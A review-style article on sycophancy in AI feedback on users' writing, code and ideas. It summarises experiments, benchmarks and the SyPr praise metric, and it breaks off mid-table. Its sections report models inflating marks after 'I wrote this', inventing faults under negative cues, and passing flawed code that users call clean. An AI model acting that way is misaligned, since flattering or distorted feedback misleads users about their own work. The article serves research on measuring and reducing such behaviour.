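# Inflated praise of users' own work in AI feedback on writing, code and ideas

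## What counts as inflated praise

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to judge their essays, code, research ideas or business plans. The judgement can be more favourable than the work deserves. Researchers have studied this mostly as *sycophancy*, meaning answers that suit the user at the expense of accuracy.

A student might ask an AI assistant to mark a weak essay out of 10. The thesis doesn't appear until the last paragraph, and two of the arguments make the same point. She then opens a new conversation and asks again with the same text, but adds "I wrote this." If the second mark is higher, something has gone wrong, because the essay hasn't changed. The first mark may be wrong too, since an experienced teacher might have given a lower one.

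The student's three added words are a *user cue*, a phrase that reveals the user's stake in the work without changing the work. "I really like this" is another. *Feedback sycophancy* is a change in the assessment caused by such a cue. *Inflated praise* is any praise or rating, whatever its cause, that is higher than the work deserves by some independent standard, such as a panel of graders for an essay or a set of tests for code. Some inflated praise may be *general leniency*, over-rating that appears even when nothing shows whose work it is.

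Suppose the essay is worth 5 out of 10, and four different assistants mark it.

| Mark without the cue | Mark with "I wrote this" | Inflation once the cue is there | Feedback sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 2 points | none |
| 5 | 7 | 2 points | 2 points |
| 6 | 7 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 5 | none | 2 points |

The assistant that gives 7 both times inflates the mark by 2 but shows no feedback sycophancy, because it is equally generous to everyone. The one that moves from 5 to 7 shows both inflation and sycophancy. In the last row, the cue corrects the mark, because this assistant is too hard on unclaimed work. A student who sees only a 7 can't tell which of the first three assistants she is using.

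A researcher can detect feedback sycophancy without judging the essay's worth, by submitting it twice and comparing the responses. This method misses an assistant that gives the essay the same inflated 7 both times. Detecting that inflation requires an outside standard, and competent graders disagree about the standard for essays and poems.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the paired comparison on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They added "I wrote" or "I really like" to some prompts, and "I did not write" or "I really dislike" to others. A second language model then compared the feedback on each text with and without the added phrase. *Feedback positivity* is the share of cases in which it judged the feedback with the phrase to be more positive.

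### Praise, agreement and reassurance

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performance or products. Agreeing with a user's opinion is separate. If the student's essay argues for abolishing homework, an assistant could agree with her and still give the essay a 4, or disagree and call the essay superb. Emotional validation, such as "I understand why you feel that way", differs from both praise and agreement because it accepts a feeling without evaluating anything.

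There is some evidence that praise and agreement are distinct behaviors in language models. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, identified patterns of activity inside the models that go with each, and could strengthen or weaken one without the other. They counted praise such as "You are fantastic" whether or not the user had earned it, so the result does not show whether models represent deserved and undeserved praise differently.

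Psychologists also sort praise by its target. *Person praise* is about the author ("You're brilliant"), *process praise* is about how the author worked ("You thought through this carefully"), and *outcome praise* is about the work produced ("That's a strong argument"). In the psychological research that Vennemeyer and colleagues review, person praise is associated with self-worth that depends on success, and process praise with greater persistence. Outcome praise probably matters most to someone deciding whether to revise, because it judges the work itself. A student who hears that her second page is strong will leave it alone, whereas hearing that she is brilliant tells her nothing about that page.

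In the same paper, *warranted praise* is the amount that the quality of a contribution justifies, given what one could expect of the person who made it. Any praise beyond that is excess. A child who works out 5 + 5 may deserve a cheer that a mathematics professor would not. Praise can properly depend on who did the work even when the mark does not. A nine-year-old's essay might earn warmer words than the same essay from a professor, while its mark on an ordinary scale stays at 5. If a user says only "I wrote this", with no hint of who they are, there is no reason to change either the praise or the mark. Vennemeyer and colleagues concede that no threshold for excess is value-free, and that people in different cultures and settings differ on how much encouragement is proper.

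### How assistants learn from preferences

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, and after that on people's preferences. Paid raters compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they like best. Developers use many such choices to train a *preference model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer and can therefore score any answer. The assistant then writes its own answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though some developers now use AI systems to supply some of the preferences. The weakness of the score is that it reflects what raters liked. If people like hearing that their essay is good, the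 training can reward saying so, even if nobody intended it.

Sharma and colleagues looked for such a pull in 15,000 pairs of answers from a preference dataset built by the AI company Anthropic. They had a language model label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and then estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, and made an answer more likely to be chosen, other things being equal. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and the effects were modest, with no single feature changing the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. The finding also concerns agreement with users in general, so applying it to praise of their work is a further inference, though a fairly natural one.

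### How far experts agree

The term "sycophancy" now covers many behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts these behaviours along two dimensions. The first is whether the answer defers to the user's *position* (a claim, an opinion) or to the user as a *person* (abilities, character, feelings). The second is whether it does so *explicitly*, through open agreement or praise, or *implicitly*, through framing, omission or tone. Further splits within position and person give a grid of eight cells.

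Feedback on someone's work doesn't fit neatly into this grid. Ye and colleagues put praise of a user's work in the same cell as praise of their intelligence, but they put the "I wrote this" type of test in two cells, explicit praise of the person and explicit agreement with an opinion. This seems right, since "I really like this poem" states an opinion the model can agree with and "I wrote this poem" identifies a person it can praise. There is also little research on this kind of feedback. Of the 70 papers, 44 are about models that give in to a user's factual error, and only 12 are about explicit praise. Only one covers the less obvious case in which a model lowers its standards or adapts its feedback to fit an assumption about the user's ability.

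Ye and colleagues then surveyed 106 researchers, who had all published on sycophancy or a related subject. Most were academics, about two thirds worked in the United States, and 47 had written one of the papers under review. Each rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

"Unwarranted praise directed at the user" averaged 1.74, the fourth-highest score. The top item, abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back, averaged 2.13. Experts broadly agreed about praise, but their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.35, which is arithmetically possible only if some of them chose neutral or lower. Across the whole list, one expert's ratings did not predict another's well. The reliability of a single rater was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect, but the average over all 106 was very stable (0.96).

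I would not lean on the 1.74 too heavily, some readers may think, and there are two reasons to share their caution.

The item already includes the word "unwarranted", so the experts agreed that undeserved praise is sycophantic, but their agreement doesn't establish when praise is undeserved. The item also describes praise of the user, whereas much feedback praises the essay.

The experts gave other behaviours lower ratings. Leaving out feedback that could hurt the user's feelings averaged 0.39, close to neutral, and a generally positive tone averaged −0.64, on the non-sycophantic side. Perhaps the experts saw the omission as tact. But an assistant can inflate its judgement without praising anything, as it does when it never mentions the student's repeated argument and lets her believe the essay is nearly done.

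The panel was more united on causes, with 88.7% agreeing that RLHF or similar preference training is the main source of sycophancy. This is informed opinion, and the survey did not test the claim.

### The objection that nobody asked the users

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object to how researchers use the word "sycophancy". They argue that sycophancy is behaviour that seeks a person's approval, so a claim of sycophancy should rest partly on how people perceive the behaviour. They sorted the existing measurements into five kinds, including prompts with an invented user, the challenge "Are you sure?" and the use of a second language model as judge. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people found the answers sycophantic, although one used human raters to assess the model's general performance. Where nobody has measured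 human perception, Batzner and colleagues would prefer a plainer label such as "agreeableness bias".

Later work has met part of this complaint. Vennemeyer and colleagues recruited two American schoolteachers, both with more than 30 years in the classroom, gave them a definition of praise and no other training, and asked them to mark answers that praised the user excessively. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the teachers scored 0.58 with each other and 0.45 on average with the researchers. So outsiders do recognise excessive praise, but they disagree about many cases. The teachers were also not the ones being praised. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to what Batzner and colleagues want by checking their sycophantic model's behaviour against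 the perceptions of the participants who used it.

The recipient's impression cannot settle whether praise is inflated. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, and others in which they rated sycophantic models as less biased. Those experiments were not about marking essays, but the same problem arises there. A student who hoped for a 7 and got one is badly placed to notice that it should have been a 5. Her impression has no bearing on whether the mark changed when she typed "I wrote this", but it does matter for what she does next, and any claim about how praise affects people needs evidence from people.

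Batzner and colleagues are still right that a paired test does not measure flattery as people experience it, let alone motive. Ye and colleagues accept the point about motive and treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, without assuming intention.

### Tone and verdict

Suppose the assistant gives the unclaimed essay a 5 and comments, "The second and third arguments repeat each other. Cut one." It gives the student who says she wrote it a 5 too, and comments, "This is hard to see in your own draft, but the second and third arguments repeat each other, so I would cut one." The second comment is kinder and just as accurate. A good teacher would also adjust her manner for a student who has to do the revising and may take criticism personally. But the arguments repeat each other whoever wrote them, so authorship cannot justify raising the mark or leaving out a fault.

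*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It describes sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between "social alignment" and "epistemic integrity", roughly between fitting an answer to the person and keeping it true. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, also focuses on the verdict. In the February 2025 version, which Ye and colleagues quote, the assistant "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user".

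The cue itself may be evidence of quality. Ye and colleagues describe a definition by Atwell and colleagues under which a shift towards the user is sycophantic only to the extent that it exceeds the shift a rational reasoner would make given the same evidence. On that view, "I really like this poem" might justify a very small rise in the assessment, since one more reader has enjoyed it. A rise is much harder to justify after "I wrote this", because people can say that about their own essays whether they are good or bad.

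Inflated praise is harder to identify when the tone conveys the verdict. Telling a writer that an essay with no thesis "just needs a little polish" is kind but false. One test is what the writer would do next. If the gentle version leads her to hand in an essay that the blunt version would have led her to rewrite, the verdict has changed along with the tone. Feedback positivity does not separate tone from verdict, because a judge that only decides which of two comments is more positive may count the kinder one as a shift even when the mark and the listed faults are identical.

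An assistant should give *calibrated critique*, which is feedback that rates work according to its quality and names its real faults, in whatever tone. Trying to reduce flattery can lead to *overcorrection*, in which the assistant criticizes work more harshly than it deserves or invents faults. An assistant that gave the student's essay a 3 with and without the cue would pass every test for feedback sycophancy, but its score would still be wrong by two points.

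## Experiments that change only what the user says about the work

If an assistant's feedback on a text changes when the user says something different about it, the user's statement may not be the cause. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two comments on the same poem will differ even when the prompts are identical. A single pair of comments is therefore weak evidence, and researchers repeat the comparison over hundreds of texts to see whether the feedback tends to change in one direction.

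### The 2023 experiment

Sharma and colleagues set the pattern for these tests. They used five assistants that are now several generations old: Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 2 from Meta.

The maths solutions came from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and language models wrote the arguments and poems. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 300 arguments, each a paragraph with a logical error in the middle, supposedly for teaching children about fallacies. Each paragraph imitated a style, such as a news article or a research report, and contained one assigned error, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation. The researchers also set a target for soundness between 1 and 9, but they always ended the prompt by asking for a very serious error, so the targets are a poor guide to each argument's actual quality. Four of the assistants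 wrote 100 poems each, in voices ranging from "a child poet" to "a revered wise poet", on pairs of themes such as grief and time.

GPT-4 compared each comment an assistant made after a cue with the baseline, which was the same assistant's comment without a cue. It had to choose the more positive of the two and could not call a tie.

The assistants frequently gave more positive feedback when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative feedback when users said they disliked it. This happened with poems and with maths solutions, where a reader can check every line.

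In one published example, Claude 2 commented on an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight is a mixture of all visible colours, and looks yellow or orange from the ground because the atmosphere scatters some colours more than others. When the user said "I really like the argument", Claude 2 called it a strong scientific argument with an accurate premise. When the user said "I really dislike the argument", Claude 2 said that the premise was flawed and that sunlight does not contain a true mix of wavelengths.

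The approving answer is correct here, since sunlight does contain all the visible colours and the sun does look white from space. The example therefore shows feedback sycophancy without inflated praise. The negative cue led the assistant to invent a fault, and a user who trusted the assistant would have thrown out a sound explanation.

### What the percentages mean

Feedback positivity is the percentage of cases in which the judge prefers the new comment to the baseline. Suppose that, out of 100 arguments, the judge prefers the new comment on 85 when the user says "I really like the argument" and on 15 when the user says "I really dislike the argument". The positivity scores are then 85% and 15%, a gap of 70 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues average this gap over the three kinds of text to measure feedback sycophancy.

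A cue with no effect would score 50%, because the judge must choose one of two comments and would pick each about half the time. By chance, the score could still fall anywhere from roughly 40% to 60% in a test of 100 texts, or from about 44% to 56% in a test of 300.

The score measures how often the feedback shifts, but not how far. An assistant whose only change is to add one friendly word to every comment when the user claims to have written the text would score 100%. Another assistant could do far more harm and score lower. Suppose it turns failing verdicts into glowing ones on 30 texts out of 100 and treats the other 70 exactly as before. The judge would prefer the new comment on those 30 and on about half of the other 70, giving a score of about 65%.

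The gap also doesn't show how much each cue contributed. A gap of 70 points can come from scores of 85% and 15%, where the assistant flatters as readily as it attacks, or from 70% and 0%, where the user's liking a text helps a little and disliking it makes the feedback more negative every time. Only the part of the gap above 50% reflects inflated praise. Whether "I wrote this" inflates feedback is therefore best judged from the score for that cue alone.

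Sharma and colleagues published these scores only as charts, so exact figures for individual assistants are hard to quote. Their measure does not record whether a comment mentions the planted fallacy.

### Crediting the idea to somebody else

The baseline in the 2023 design names no author. The attribution test in Syco-bench, a public benchmark of flattery and deference, instead measures how much more a model favours an idea when the prompt credits it to the user rather than to someone else. This is closer to what people usually have in mind when they worry about flattery, because both versions name an author and only the user is in the conversation. However, a gap between the two versions could come from generosity to the user or from harshness towards the other person. A third version with no author would separate these two effects.

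The benchmark's three other tests measure whether the model sides with the user against a friend, whether its position follows the user's, and whether it plays along with delusional statements. Models differ substantially on each test, but the correlations between tests are generally weak, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to its scores on the others. Syco-bench suggests that the tests may capture separate behaviours, or that some of them may not measure sycophancy very well. Either way, a developer who has taught a model to stop echoing opinions cannot assume that it has also stopped favouring users' ideas.

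*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) covers personal disclosures, not work, but suggests one form that favouritism may take. It compares how models judge the same account of an experience, action or opinion when it is the user's own and when it is not. It reports that models speaking to the user sometimes softened a negative judgement, but more often withheld it and became agreeable or non-committal. They were even less oppositional when given information about the user's emotional state. If feedback on essays works the same way, a researcher who counts compliments will miss much of the effect, since the main change is that models leave out criticism.

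### Code that the user calls clean

Code is a useful test case because other people have often already labelled its faults. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) asked models to look for four *code smells*, which are signs of poor design in programs that may run perfectly well. A Blob is a class (a unit that bundles data with the operations on it) that does too much. A Data Class holds data and does almost nothing with it. A Long Method is an operation that is too long, and Feature Envy means that an operation relies more on another class than on its own.

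The researchers took 175 samples of each code smell from a labelled dataset and tested two small open models on them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. A neutral prompt asked for a severity level, from "none" to "critical". Three slanted prompts gave the model a reason to think the code was fine. In the first, the user was "100% confident that this code is perfectly clean". In the second, the code had supposedly passed an automatic checker with no warnings, and in the third, it supposedly followed all the accepted principles of good design.

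All three slanted prompts also asked the model to answer "none", so a model that does so may be deferring to the user's opinion of the code or simply following an instruction. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The prompts also never said who wrote the code. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) criticise earlier sycophancy tests for this sort of loaded wording and propose instead a bet between two people, in which siding with the user means somebody else loses.

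Another problem is that the claim about the automatic checker, if true, would be a good reason to expect clean code, so changing the answer could be rational. *BASIL* (2025) makes this point about such prompts in general. The claim was false for the faulty samples, but the model could check it only by reading the code.

The slanted prompts still had large effects. The table shows the range across both models and all three slanted prompts. A *flip* is an answer that differs from the model's answer after the neutral prompt. The last two columns show the share of genuine smells that the models found.

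| Smell | Flips, slanted prompts | Flips, evidence-first prompt | Smells found, slanted prompts | Smells found, evidence-first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 43–51% | 12.5–16% | 3–37% | 43–56% |
| Feature Envy | 66–73% | 18–20% | 0–36% | 39–59% |
| Data Class | 58–64% | 41–46% | 2–17% | 35–52% |
| Long Method | 38–53% | 22–27% | 0–58% | 56–63% |

Qwen's result on Feature Envy looks like the most extreme case. After each of the slanted prompts, it answered "none" for every sample. The 73% flip rate therefore means that it had reported a smell in about 127 of the 175 samples after the neutral prompt. Only 42 samples in the dataset contain Feature Envy, so at least 85 of those flips replaced a false alarm with the right answer. The slanted prompts corrected Qwen on most of the clean code but also stopped it from detecting any real smells. The flip rate counts both changes as instability.

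Fahad and colleagues also report a "false alignment rate", which they define as the share of slanted prompts that lead to incorrect agreement. The rate exceeds 90% in most of the slanted conditions, but it seems to include correct agreement too. With the evidence-first prompt, for example, Qwen found 63% of the genuine Long Methods, so it can have wrongly passed at most 37% of them, yet the reported rate is 69%. The share of smells found is a safer measure, but the published detection results leave out the neutral prompt, so readers can't tell exactly how much the slanted prompts reduced detection.

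The researchers' proposed remedy was the evidence-first prompt, which quoted the user's comment and told the model to treat it as an unverified claim. The model then had to go through a checklist of visible signs of the code smell before rating its severity by how many it found. Llama's detection of Feature Envy rose from between 0% and 36% after the slanted prompts to 59% with the remedy. The gain was less clear for Long Methods, because Llama found 58% after one slanted prompt and 56% with the remedy.

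According to the paper's summary, the remedy reduced flips to between 12% and 26%, but on Data Class they stayed above 41% for both models. Only 18% of Qwen's Data Class warnings pointed to a real smell. The remedy combined a warning about the user's comment, a checklist and a counting rule, and the results don't show which contributed most to the improvement.

The explanations that came with the verdicts suggest that sycophancy can be hard to spot by tone. Fahad and colleagues sorted the words in each explanation into hedging, agreement with the user, and technical talk about the code. For Blobs, slanted prompts could raise Qwen's share of agreeing words from 7% to 23%, roughly as expected. For Feature Envy, the technical share rose from 82% after the neutral prompt to between 91% and 99% after the slanted ones, even as Qwen's verdicts got worse and it missed every genuine case.

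### Separating what the model concludes from how it sounds

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, scored tone and verdict separately, which feedback positivity does not do. They gave an unnamed model a summary of a study's results and asked what the results meant. One summary described a real effect. In another, the length of the answers explained an apparent change (a confound). A third reported no effect in a sample large enough to make that result informative, and a fourth reported no clear effect in a sample too small to settle anything.

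The user asked for a balanced description, complete honesty, the strongest positive case, or brutal criticism. Balani and Panda collected 30 answers for each combination of summary and request, 480 in all. A second language model, given the correct interpretation, marked whether each answer reached a wrong conclusion and whether its tone was more positive or negative than that of a neutral account.

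Each cell gives the share of answers with a wrong conclusion, followed by the share with a shifted tone.

| Results in the summary | Balanced description | Complete honesty | Strongest positive case | Brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 3% / 47% | 97% / 100% |
| Confounded | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 13% | 0% / 83% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 90% | 7% / 100% |
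| No clear effect, small sample | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 100% / 97% | 70% / 100% |

Asking for brutal criticism harmed the answers most. When the effect was real, 29 of 30 answers wrongly cast doubt on it, citing the sample size or calling the results suspiciously uniform. Users who ask for harshness to avoid flattery may therefore get unwarranted criticism instead.

Asking for the strongest positive case had a surprisingly small effect on the conclusions. Every answer in the bottom row was wrong, but in an unflattering direction. Most declined to claim a positive result but described the study as good evidence of no effect, when it was too small to show that. Over all 480 answers, the judge found only 5 that made the results look better than they were. The tone changed a great deal, however. When a large study had found nothing, 90% of the answers to the positive request shifted in tone, but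 none reached a wrong conclusion.

Balani and Panda write in their abstract that a confound blocks both kinds of shift almost entirely. Their figures support this for conclusions but not for tone, which shifted in 83% of the answers to the brutal request. The tone scores may also be unreliable, because the judge was supposed to mark a tone shift only where the conclusion stayed essentially correct, yet in two cells nearly every answer was marked as shifting in both tone and conclusion. Each row is based on a single summary that the model read repeatedly, so the results may reflect those four summaries more than data analysis in general.

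The four requests differed, but all of them described the work as a study the user had run. With the balanced request, the model reached a wrong conclusion in 1 of 120 answers, so ownership alone evidently did not prevent an accurate report here. The experiment did not include the same request about somebody else's study, so it does not show whether ownership made any difference.

### Labels that have nothing to do with the user

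Models also change their ratings when the prompt names an author who is not the user. These experiments serve as a control because the named author is not in the conversation, so sparing the author's feelings cannot explain the change.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, then had the same four models rate their agreement with each statement. Each statement appeared under ten conditions, either with no source or with a label naming a person, a person from a particular country, or an AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no source, average agreement was generally above 90%, whichever model had written the statement.

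Agreement fell in all four models when the author was labelled "a person from China". The largest overall drop was about 6 points, in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, whose agreement fell by 24 points on international politics. In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle. Rating agreement with political statements differs considerably from marking an essay, but the wording of the statement was the same both times.

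Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, doubts that dislike of Chinese authors explains the Taiwan case. He thinks the model may be reacting to the fit between a source and its message. To test this, he attributed texts from both sides of a debate to each source. If a model simply preferred one source, the gap between two sources would be the same whatever the text.

Loi found that the effect of a source label depended on the text. GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about national security at 0.36 out of 1 when the label was CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and at 0.64 when it was College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the ratings were 0.74 and 0.72. The gap also changed with the text in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem persists in newer models. In GPT-4o, the change was small on every pair he tried. He didn't test a version without a label, so the CODEPINK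 label may have lowered the score or the College Republicans label may have raised it. He also warns that the fit between source and argument is only one possible explanation, because the organisations also differ in familiarity and expertise. Still, the models were rating an argument's strength, which is much closer to giving feedback on work than agreeing with a claim is.

In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) found that models rated the same stories higher on average when told that a human had written them. The researchers had ChatGPT write three Italian stories in the manner of Roald Dahl, then told four models that the author was a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. The models completed 3,600 questionnaires. On a seven-point scale for beauty, the stories averaged 5.34 when credited to a human and 4.92 when credited to an AI. On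 a five-point scale for whether the story could win a literary prize, the averages were 3.09 and 2.35. Stories credited to a human and an AI together scored in between on both scales.

The label made little difference when the question had a more definite answer, such as whether the story contained violence. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that a model can apply explicit criteria to such questions, while the label can more easily influence its judgment of beauty. They also note that these questions allowed only yes-or-no answers, which could hide small shifts. If their first explanation is right, a label should affect the answer less when a user asks whether an essay states its thesis on the first page than when the user asks whether the essay is good.

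People respond to the same labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. The judges, 556 people and 13 models, chose the version that better matched the intended style. The models chose GPT-4's version 49% of the time without labels, 30% with correct labels and 64% with the labels swapped. Swapping the correct labels thus shifted the models' choices by 34 points, compared with 14 for people. The effect appeared in all 13 models and persisted when the labels were "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", which should have favoured the machine.

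Telling a model that it wrote the text has less consistent effects. In the ratings by Germani and Spitale, three of the four models agreed less with statements they were told they had written. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) examines research proposals, which users do bring to assistants. It reports that labelling a proposal as the judge's own or as another's shifted its scores, while the true authorship made no significant difference. The shift ran in the opposite direction for feasibility, so neither label raised scores on every criterion.

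### Is the model pleasing the user?

These results weaken the common inference that a model gives a higher rating after "I wrote this" to please the user. The label "human" can move a rating by half a point, and the label "CODEPINK" can move one by a quarter of the scale, so the model may just be sensitive to information about authors.

The phrase "I wrote this" contains some of that information, because it implies that a human wrote the text. In the 2023 experiment, language models wrote the arguments and poems, and the baseline named no author. If those assistants shared the preference for human authors that later models show, part of any rise in praise after "I wrote this" could come from that preference, and would also have appeared if the poem were a stranger's. The size of that part is unknown, because the experiment had no version in which another person claimed the poem.

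A general preference for human authors can't explain the results for "I really like the argument" and "I really dislike the argument". Neither phrase indicates who wrote the argument, but the feedback was still more positive when the user liked it and more negative when the user disliked it.

A reader's approval may be slight evidence that a poem is good, but a user's dislike of a passage about sunlight was no reason to deny that sunlight contains all the visible colours. Training results offer some further support, since Sharma and colleagues found that feedback sycophancy increased while Claude 2 was being optimised against a model of human preferences. The evidence that models accommodate the user is therefore reasonably good where the cue is the user's attitude, and weaker where it is authorship.

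Even when the user expresses an attitude toward the work, the model's responses may not come from a single disposition to please. The four Syco-bench scores correlate only weakly, though such a disposition should raise them all together. The code-smell and data-analysis experiments suggest another possible explanation, which is obedience. A model that answers "none" because the user asked for "none", or attacks a sound study because the user asked for an attack, is following instructions. The user may be no better off, but the remedy could be different, since the user can leave out the instruction.

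If a student's mark rises after she says "I wrote this", the new mark is misleading whatever the cause, but knowing the cause helps predict when the inflation will happen again. If the model favours human authors in general, it will also overrate her classmate's essay, whoever asks. If it accommodates the user, it will give her essay the higher mark when she asks and favour her classmate's when the classmate asks.

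An experiment could easily separate these possibilities. The model would be given the same essay described as the user's work, a named stranger's or an AI's, or with no author given. In each case, the user would say they liked it, say they disliked it or express no view. If the model is accommodating the user, it should rate the essay differently when it is presented as the user's than when it is presented as the stranger's. If the model prefers human authors, it should rate those two versions the same, and both higher than the version attributed to an AI.

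It would also be worth crossing labels with texts, as Loi does, and running the whole comparison on strong and weak essays. If a cue raises every essay by one point, the scores are inflated but the ranking is unchanged. The average rise would be the same if the cue left an essay worth 8 at 8 and raised one worth 3 to 5, but all of the inflation would then go to the writer who most needed to hear that the essay was poor.

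## Measuring praise against what the work deserved

A paired test compares an assistant's responses with each other, so it can't show whether the work deserved the praise. SyPr, the measure that Vennemeyer and colleagues introduced in *Sycophantic Praise*, tries to show this by estimating how much praise a contribution warrants and counting only the praise beyond that amount.

### How the score works

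A language model first labels each sentence of the assistant's answer as person praise, process praise, outcome praise or no praise, and rates the intensity of any praise from 1 to 7 by matching it to examples. "Yes, that's correct" is a 1, and "You're already thinking deeply and forming your own opinions—that's brave and wonderful" is a 7. Encouragement such as "Keep trying" doesn't count as praise unless it also evaluates something. The result is the *observed praise*, P.

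Two more numbers, each between 0 and 1, describe the situation. V is the quality of the contribution, and E is the ability one would expect of the person who made it. The warranted praise, W, depends on the difference between them:

W = α · σ(β₀ + βΔ · (V − E))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number α is therefore the most praise that anything can warrant. β₀ sets how much praise someone deserves for doing just as well as expected, and βΔ sets how steeply the amount rises when they do better. The excess is whatever remains once the warranted praise has been subtracted:

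X = max(0, P − W)

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 2, β₀ = −1 and βΔ = 4, and that three users receive the same compliment, with P = 1.3.

| Contribution | V | E | Warranted praise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answer from someone able | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Answer that just meets expectations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Strong answer from a beginner | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.60 | none |

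In the first row, V − E is −0.4, so the input to σ is −1 + 4 × (−0.4) = −2.6. The logistic function converts this to about 0.07, and doubling it gives 0.14. Nearly all of the compliment is excess, though the beginner could have received a warmer compliment without any excess.

SyPr calculates the excess separately for person, process and outcome praise, then combines the three with different weights. Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted the parameters to their own judgements of which answers praised the user too much. The fitting pushed acceptable answers towards a score of zero and excessive ones above 0.05.

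The score can't go below zero, so it doesn't register praise that falls short of what the work deserved. An assistant that never praised anyone would get a perfect score, however inaccurate its feedback.

### The test cases

Each of the 13,200 cases combines a user's message with a persona. In three of the six domains, the user answers school maths problems or multiple-choice questions in economics or chemistry, and the answer can be checked as right or wrong. The other three domains are interpretive and cover moral dilemmas and statements that the user considers profound, at low, medium or high quality.

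The personas range from a five-year-old to a professor of the subject. Some say who they are ("I am a chemistry professor"), and others reveal their ability over a few turns of conversation. Every message appears once on its own and once followed by "What do you think?"

Vennemeyer and colleagues ran the cases on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3 30B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also judged 1,000 answers from the first two models by hand, which gives a second set of rates that doesn't depend on the formula.

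### Does the score match human judgement?

*AUROC* is the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen answer that the annotators called excessive higher than a randomly chosen answer that they accepted, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SyPr reached 0.919 on answers held back from the fitting. GPT-5.4, given the whole conversation and a five-point rubric for sycophantic praise, reached only 0.700.

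Most of that gap comes from counting praise carefully. The amount of observed praise alone scored 0.851. Allowing for the quality of the contribution raised the score to 0.863, and comparing quality with expected ability raised it to 0.919. Measures of emotional validation and of accepting the user's framing did no better than chance, at 0.48 and 0.49, so a warm answer is not especially likely to overpraise.

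The comparison with GPT-5.4 was also a little unfair, because SyPr was fitted to the researchers' own labels while GPT-5.4 had only a rubric. The labels from the two schoolteachers described earlier are a better test, since they weren't used in the fitting. Against those labels, GPT-5.4 scored 0.699, almost the same as before, while SyPr fell to 0.843. SyPr was still clearly ahead, but some of its original lead evidently came from fitting the researchers' own sense of how much praise is too much. The teachers agreed with the researchers only moderately, so no measure could have matched both groups closely.

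Including expected ability improves the measure less when it is trained on one model's answers and tested on another's. With training on Claude and testing on GPT-5.4, counting praise alone scored 0.947 and the full measure scored 0.961. With the models swapped, the scores were 0.785 and 0.815. There is therefore good evidence that SyPr detects overpraise, but weaker evidence for its particular account of what praise people deserve.

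### How often the praise was excessive

| Model | Answers with any praise | Excessive, by SyPr | Excessive, by human annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | not annotated |
| Qwen 3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | not annotated |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% |

The first column overstates the problem because it counts "Yes, that's correct" as praise. The last two columns rank GPT-5.4 and Claude differently. Claude overpraised less often than GPT-5.4 by SyPr but slightly more often by human annotation, though the margins of error, a little over 3 points each, are too wide to separate the two. Claude's human-annotated rate is far enough above its SyPr rate of 12.0% to suggest that the formula misses some of its excess praise, unless the annotated sample contained a different mix of cases.

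The differences between domains are much larger than those between models. These are the human-annotated rates:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
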